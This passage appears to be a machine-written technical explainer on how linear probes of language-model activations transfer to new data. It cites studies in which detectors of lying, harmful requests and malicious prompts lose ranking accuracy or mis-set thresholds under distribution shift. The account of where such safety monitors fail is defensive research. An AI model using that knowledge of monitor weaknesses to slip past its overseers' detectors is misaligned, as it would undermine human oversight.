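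A poorly placed threshold may explain much of the drop in accuracy for the hypothetical grammatical number probe, which scored 95% on newspaper text but 80% on interview transcripts. Suppose its AUROC on the transcripts is 0.97, and a new threshold, chosen on a few labelled transcripts and tested on the rest, raises accuracy to 91%. The old threshold then accounts for 11 of the 15 points lost, and other causes account for 4. If the AUROC had fallen to 0.6, no threshold would have helped much, and the researcher should have checked whether the probe was detecting a correlated property instead.

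Ying and colleagues also studied what determines AUROC on new data. They compared an existing probe with one trained on the new data, using

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

where u and v are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the new activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Across several models, layers and types of property, it had a nearly linear relationship with the first probe's AUROC, with R² between 0.935 and 0.994. Ordinary cosine similarity, which compares the weights without considering the data, had an R² as low as 0.057. A researcher needs labels from the new data to calculate the measure, and because it ignores b, it can't show whether the old threshold still works.

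A probe's ranking of examples often transfers to new data better than its threshold does. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors on every pair of 20 domains. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. Thresholds set to give 5% false alarms in one domain typically gave 7% in another, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts by holding out one dataset at a time, and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

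A probe can also fail to rank examples correctly on new kinds of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found milder forms of both problems. On Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC for medical answers was 0.733 in textbook style, 0.753 in patients' language and 0.669 in clinical notes, and the paper warns that thresholds don't carry over between styles even when AUROC does.

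Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured order and threshold separately for probes that detect harmful requests. He fitted them on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests and chose thresholds that would catch about 95% of the harmful ones. He then tested them on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it. Across five models, the results were:

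| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC on the original kind of data | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC on the matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 |
| Pairs with the harmful request scored higher | 82.9–92.9% |
| Harmful requests detected | 94.3–100% |
| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | 68.6–98.6% |

The old thresholds flagged most requests, both harmful and legitimate, so they were nearly useless here. New thresholds helped but still gave an average error of 22.9% to 32.9%. The scores probably reflected topic as well as harm, so a legitimate request about malware could score higher than a harmful one about something else. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs for three of the models, the probes could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, so the activations had contained that information.

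A probe's overall AUROC can also be high when the probe does poorly on the comparison a researcher cares about. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) therefore calculates AUROC both across all programs and within each programming problem. Suppose 8 of 10 answers to an easy problem are right and 2 of 10 to a hard one. A probe that gives every answer to the easy problem 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1 has an overall AUROC of 0.80, although it has only learned which problem is easy. Within each problem its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

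A researcher should report AUROC, accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance and accuracy after refitting the threshold, together with the share of positive examples. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows why that share matters, using probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On new data where only 13% to 29% of examples were positive, the original thresholds were on average 23 points less accurate than the best possible ones. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. But even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready".
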